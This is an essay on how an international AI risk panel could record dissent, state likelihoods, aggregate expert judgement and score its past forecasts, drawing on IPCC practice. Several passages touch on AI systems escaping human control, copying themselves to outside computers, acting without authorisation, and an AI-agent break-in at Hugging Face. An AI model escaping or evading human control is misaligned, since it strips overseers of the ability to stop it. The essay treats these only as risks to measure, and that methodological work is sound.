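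The IPCC's rules allow minority reports, but members rarely use them, probably because they don't want to look difficult. An AI panel could make signed minority statements routine. Any member could write up to 300 words on a finding, cite evidence, and state what would change their mind. The panel would print the statement and a reply of the same length directly below the finding, in both the full report and the summary. Neither side could edit the other's text.

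A member could misuse this right to dissent on behalf of a government or a firm. Suppose an expert employed by a ministry disputes a finding about a model from their country's leading company, and the next day the minister announces that the UN's own scientists are divided. The panel can't know the expert's motives, and the expert may be sincere. If Crippa and Bayer are right about career incentives, people can favour their own government without being asked to.

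A panel can check a dissenting expert's argument more easily than their motive. The statement would have to meet the panel's usual standard for evidence, the expert's employer would appear beside the signature, and the vote would show that 37 of 40 members disagreed. The panel could also keep a public record of each member's dissents. If a member objects to six findings out of 30, and those are the same six that would cost their employer money, the odds of a match by chance are about 1 in 600,000. The member should have to explain the pattern, which may be innocent, since people know most about the field they work in.

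Every chapter would have to include a passage on unlikely but severe outcomes. It would describe the worst outcome that the evidence can't exclude, the steps that would have to happen first, and the early signs of each step. If the authors can't agree on a probability, they would print the range of their estimates. If they can't set an upper limit, they would say so next to the main figure, where the 2007 sea-level warning should have appeared.

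Campaigners could use this passage to get frightening stories into an official report, and tired authors could repeat the same paragraph in every edition. A detailed story also sounds more convincing than it should. If a disaster needs five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole chain is only about 3%. Authors should mark each step as observed, shown in a laboratory or assumed. They should also look for other routes to the same disaster, since these would raise its total probability. When the evidence rules out an outcome that earlier editions took seriously, authors should report that here too.

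For each main finding, the panel assigns a critic to write the best case that the draft is wrong, before outside reviewers see it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who play devil's advocate stimulate less original thinking in a group than people who really disagree. So the panel should choose somebody who doubts the finding, and look outside if no member does. A finding about severe risk may need two critics, one who thinks the draft is too alarming and one who thinks it is too calm.

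A chair could appoint a friendly critic and then present a finding as thoroughly tested. A hostile critic could send 200 pages of objections a week before the deadline. To prevent both, members who voted against a finding in the last edition could nominate the critic, who would have two weeks to write at most five pages. The panel would publish the criticism and its own reply, and no objection could postpone an edition.

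All this disagreement can bury the points on which nearly everyone agrees, a drawback that van der Sluijs and colleagues acknowledge in their own preference for more openness. The summary should therefore start with the findings that at least nine voters in ten support, and give the full treatment only to those that divide the panel. A contested finding might look like this, with invented figures:

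> Current AI systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, where "escape" means that nobody could shut them down within 30 days. Of the members who responded, 24 agreed with this statement, 7 disagreed, and 9 said it was outside their field. Members' estimates of the chance that an AI system escapes human control by 2031 ranged from below 0.1% to 50%, with a median of 3%. Two minority statements and a reply follow.

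If the next edition repeated the sentence with 15 members in agreement and 16 against, readers would know there was no longer a consensus, even if the editors never used the word "consensus".

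## Stating confidence and checking past reports against events

Readers who learn that 24 of 40 members accept a finding still don't know how sure those members are, or how often the panel has been right when it was that sure before. To answer both questions, a panel has to state its confidence consistently and later compare those statements with what happened. Climate scientists have much more practice at this than anyone who assesses AI.

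### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC rewrote its guidance on uncertainty in 2010, partly in response to an outside review of its procedures that year. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave authors two scales. The IPCC says its sixth assessment followed the same approach.

Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five confidence levels from "very low" to "very high". They have some freedom in combining the two ratings, and the confidence level is not a probability.

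Likelihood is a probability expressed in words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen heads half the time can put the chance of heads at 50% with very high confidence, while someone who has never seen the coin may also guess 50%, but with low confidence. Under the guidance, authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. They should normally have high or very high confidence in any likelihood they give for an event, and can then leave the confidence level out.

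In 2007, the IPCC reported that average temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere were "very likely" higher in the second half of the 20th century than in any other 50-year period of the past 500 years, and "likely" the highest in at least 1,300 years. In that report, "very likely" meant a chance of at least 90%, and "likely" meant at least 66%.

The ranges overlap, which is a weakness. "Likely" extends to 100%, so a strict reader can't tell whether an author who uses it means 70% or 95%.

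### How readers misread the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understand these terms as the IPCC intends. They recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, another could open the IPCC's table with a click, and two groups saw a numerical range beside each term.

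Among volunteers whose text didn't include numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, although the IPCC uses the term to mean less than 10%. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. A table defining the terms helped only a little. Printing the numbers in the text reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

Budescu's team repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses to eight sentences. As before, some people had the words and the separate table, and others saw the numbers in each sentence. The results below come from Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*.

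| Term | IPCC meaning | Correct with a separate table | Correct with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reported that the overall share of correct readings rose from 27% to 40%. In every sample, people understood the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, said that the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%.

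The scale causes some of this. "Very likely" covers only 90% to 100%, so a reader who is slightly off will nearly always be too low. The volunteers were members of the public, and officials who use the reports every week may do better. Still, about three in five answers were wrong even when the sentence included the right numbers. Some volunteers may have given their own opinion of the claim instead of the authors'.

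Budescu also wants the IPCC to redefine its words to match everyday usage, so that "likely" might mean 60 to 85%. His team found that about 40% of British and Australian answers matched such definitions, compared with 26% for the official ones. But changing the definitions would make old and new reports harder to compare. Printing the numbers works about as well and avoids this problem. A new AI panel has no old definitions to stay consistent with, so it could put the probability first and use the word only as a supplement.

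### Getting numbers from experts

Authors can print a probability only if they have one, and for most AI risks neither statistics nor models will supply it. Formal expert elicitation usually has four steps:

1. Each expert answers alone. A facilitator asks for a best estimate and a range, typically one that the expert thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.
2. The facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts discuss their reasons.
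3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates into one distribution and publishes it with the individual answers.

The order matters because, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn, groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Confidentiality also makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), each expert confidentially gave the facilitator a lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimate, and the group saw the results without names.

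Combining experts' estimates by averaging the end points of their ranges can give a misleading result. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider almost impossible. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps both possibilities, with a wide gap between them.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' best estimates was 533, but the median of their combined probability distributions was close to 200.

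### Equal weights or Cooke's method

The simplest way to combine distributions is to give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers but the experts don't.

For each test question, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, the true answers should fall below the range once, in its lower half nine times, in its upper half nine times and above it once. Cooke's method measures the departure from this pattern as

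T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where N is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four parts, and pₖ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pattern | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
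| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

The method then multiplies this score by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If A and B gave equally narrow ranges, A would get 99% of their combined weight, even though B's ranges contained the true value 12 times out of 20.

Such overconfidence is common. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the method were statistically accurate. It is therefore reasonable to treat experts differently, provided that the differences in their accuracy last.

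Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the winner was decided by the method's own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports a similar result, 32 wins in 33 later studies, when researchers again used the same questions to set the weights and to compare the methods.

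Cooke and colleagues partly answered the objection. In 49 studies with 530 experts, they set the weights using about 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance-weighted forecasts scored best in 42 of the studies. The team also shuffled answers at random between experts and found that luck could not explain how much the real experts differed. However, the comparison used the method's own scoring formula, and Cooke led the work.

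In those results, performance weights scored better overall because they gave narrower ranges, although equal weights were slightly better calibrated. Most of the gain in accuracy came from combining the experts' full distributions instead of averaging their best estimates. Averaging best estimates gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted distributions, while switching from equal to performance weights reduced errors by only about another 12%. A panel on catastrophic risk that asks every expert for a full range and combines the distributions equally gets most of the benefit with much less work.

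Critics also doubt that a short test can rank experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, but a typical study has ten or twenty questions. The problem is worse when the questions are related. In the simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

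This problem is severe for AI. A facilitator could write 20 test questions about benchmark scores, task lengths and prices, but the answers would all depend on how fast AI progressed that year. If progress was faster than everyone expected, an expert could miss most of the questions in the same direction and lose nearly all their weight because of one mistake.

The test questions would also have little in common with the questions that matter most. There is no past rate of AI systems permanently escaping human control to consult, and an expert who predicts benchmark scores well may have no special knowledge of that risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with an outstanding record put it at about 0.4%. When the institute later checked the short-term questions,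 it found that participants' accuracy on them did not predict their beliefs about the long-term risk.

Nuclear engineers estimated the risk of rare disasters by breaking them into smaller failures that they could estimate separately. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to a 1975 study of American reactors and explain that it fits AI badly because it assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system could fail. A panel can still use part of the approach by asking experts about early steps towards a disaster, such as whether an AI system will copy itself to an outside computer within two years, and then checking their answers. For the disaster itself, the panel should weight experts equally and publish the whole spread of their estimates.

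### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the usual measure of how well stated probabilities match events. It is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a perfect score is zero. Here is an invented example with four statements about 2028.

| Statement | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public model completes 40-hour tasks half the time on a named test | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
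| Two named databases record more than 50 serious incidents | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| An AI system acts without authorisation for over a day before anyone stops it | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| Employment of young workers in exposed occupations falls by at least 3% | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |

The gaps add up to 0.70, so the Brier score is 0.175. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Critics cited by Calleo have pointed out that Cooke's calibration score doesn't have this property.

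Vague statements cannot be checked this way. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim version of the AI Safety Report, stated that large-scale effects on the labour market "could emerge". The statement gives no date, probability or threshold for "large-scale", so it would not be wrong if nothing happened by 2030, and it could still be cited as a warning if millions of people lost their jobs. If a decade passed without such effects, a reader who took "could" to mean 5% would give the report a Brier score of 0.0025, while one who took it to mean 60% would give it 0.36.

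Even precise forecasts of rare events are very hard to check against outcomes. Suppose one panel puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 10%. After ten years without one, the evidence favours the lower estimate by only about 2.6 to 1. A Brier score can show whether a panel is good at judging ordinary developments, and if it is, that is a reason to trust it somewhat more on rare events.

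### What audits of climate projections found

The best-known check of old climate projections is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues. They searched for every early paper that projected both future temperatures and the gases causing the warming, and added the projections from the first three IPCC assessments. They then compared the resulting 17 projections, published from 1970 onwards, with observations up to 2017. Including every paper that meets a set rule prevents an author from picking only the successes.

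Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Four were too warm and three too cool. Many of the misses came from wrong guesses about future emissions, which depend on economics and politics more than physics. The team therefore calculated how much each model warmed for a given amount of extra heating, and on that measure 14 of the 17 agreed with observations.

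The count of 14 is more useful to a scientist who wants to know whether the models represent the climate correctly, and the count of ten to a government that had planned its coastal defences around the projected temperature. A wide margin of error makes agreement easier. There is also a small conflict of interest, since one of the four researchers works at the NASA institute that produced several of the projections, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

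Some of the early projections were right partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the air responds at once to extra heating, which ignored the heat going into the ocean and made the projected warming too strong. They also counted carbon dioxide as the only source of extra heating, which made the heating too weak.

Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues found something similar for sea level in 2025. The IPCC's 1996 report projected a most likely rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by 9 centimetres, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Because the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, its estimates for the other causes combined must have been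 about 1 centimetre too high.

"Spot on" is fair for the total, but the ice sheets' contribution could speed up most, and the IPCC had the same trouble with it in its 2007 projections. A coastal planner who saw only the accurate total would trust the next projection too much, so an audit should check the parts of a forecast as well as the total.

### Checking the early AI reports

The AI Safety Report is still too new for a check on that scale, but its interim version came out in May 2024, and some of its statements are now old enough to compare with events. The table covers five subjects from the interim version's executive summary: computing power, hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and safeguards. For each subject, it uses the statement that gave a number for a later date or, if there was none, the clearest statement of a limit on what was then possible or known. The selection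 did not depend on what happened afterwards.

| Subject | Statement in May 2024 | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | If trends continue, developers will train some models with 40 to 100 times as much computing power by the end of 2026 as the largest published in 2023 | Leading developers rarely publish the figure | No score possible yet |
| Hacking | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks | AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Overtaken |
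| Biological weapons | No clear evidence that AI helps more than the internet does | The UN panel could not reach a confident conclusion in July 2026 | Undecided |
| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current systems lack the capabilities | Depends on the definition | Disputed |
| Safeguards | No known method gives strong assurances against harm | Staff at leading developers still worry that they can't contain their strongest models | Holds |

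Of the five statements, one still holds, one no longer does, and nobody can tell whether the other three do. The statement about hacking was reasonable when the authors wrote it, but it soon became outdated. By January 2025, the first full edition already reported that AI systems could do cybersecurity tasks of low and medium difficulty.

The forecast of computing power is the most precise of the five and should have been the easiest to score. It is consistent with the report's own growth figure, since quadrupling every year for three years gives a factor of 64. But the report didn't name a source that would settle the forecast, and it made the forecast conditional on trends continuing. The January 2025 edition repeated the forecast, at roughly 100 times, again without naming a source.

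The interim report defined loss of control differently, as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they are clearly causing harm. The break-in at Hugging Face did not meet that definition, because people regained control, but it comes much closer to meeting the one in the UN panel's September brief. The same doubt applies to the consensus in the January 2025 edition.

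This small sample can't show that AI panels tend to understate progress. Four of the five statements describe something that was not yet possible or not yet proven, and such statements can only be wrong by understating progress. A fair test would need an equal number of predictions that something will happen.

The interim report also described the range of expert opinion about the future. Some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or likely. This summary was honest, but it covered almost every outcome. If the report had included a probability from each group, readers could now see which group had judged the next two years better.

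The 2026 edition added forecasts and scenarios, but one of its three paths for AI progress up to 2030 (slower, at the recent rate or faster) will almost certainly come true, so the list alone can't be wrong. The third edition could make them testable by giving each path a probability and a boundary. For example, "slower" could mean that the length of tasks AI can complete takes more than 12 months to double, and "faster" that it takes less than four months.

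### A procedure for scoring each edition

A panel could publish ten to twenty scoreable statements in every edition and have outsiders score them in the next. The work would go like this:

1. The authors take about half the statements from the measures in the question register and the rest from the edition's main findings. At least a third should predict that something will not happen.
2. Each statement names an event, a deadline, a probability and the source that will settle it, with a second source in case the first disappears.
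3. Members estimate the probabilities separately, discuss them and estimate again. The panel prints the equally weighted average and the full range.
4. Before the next edition, three scorers who wrote none of the text decide whether each event happened. They see the statements but not the probabilities, so they can't favour the panel in a close case.
5. The next edition lists every statement with its result and the overall Brier score. If an assumption failed, as with emissions in the climate projections, the panel may add a corrected score beside the original but not replace it.

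In a yearly report, most forecasts would have deadlines within 12 months, but a few should have deadlines five or ten years away, and every later edition should repeat those until their deadlines pass. Otherwise, a panel meant to last for decades would learn only how well it predicts the next year.

A panel can make its record look good by choosing easy questions. It would earn an almost perfect score by predicting fifteen times, at 99% confidence, that the sun will rise. The panel should therefore have outside forecasters answer the same questions at the same time, and publish both scores. If the outsiders do just as well without reading the draft, the experts have added nothing on those questions.

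One edition's Brier score is weak evidence of how well calibrated a panel is. A perfectly calibrated panel that gives fifteen independent statements a 70% chance each will score 0.21 on average, but luck alone can easily move the score anywhere from 0.12 to 0.30. After five editions and 75 statements, that range narrows to about 0.17 to 0.25. In practice it will be somewhat wider, because a single surprise in AI can make several statements wrong at once.

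A bad score should lead to changes in how the panel works. If events that one panel called 90% likely happen only 60% of the time, the next panel should see that figure before it makes its own estimates. It should also find out whether the errors came from one chapter, one method or one shared assumption.
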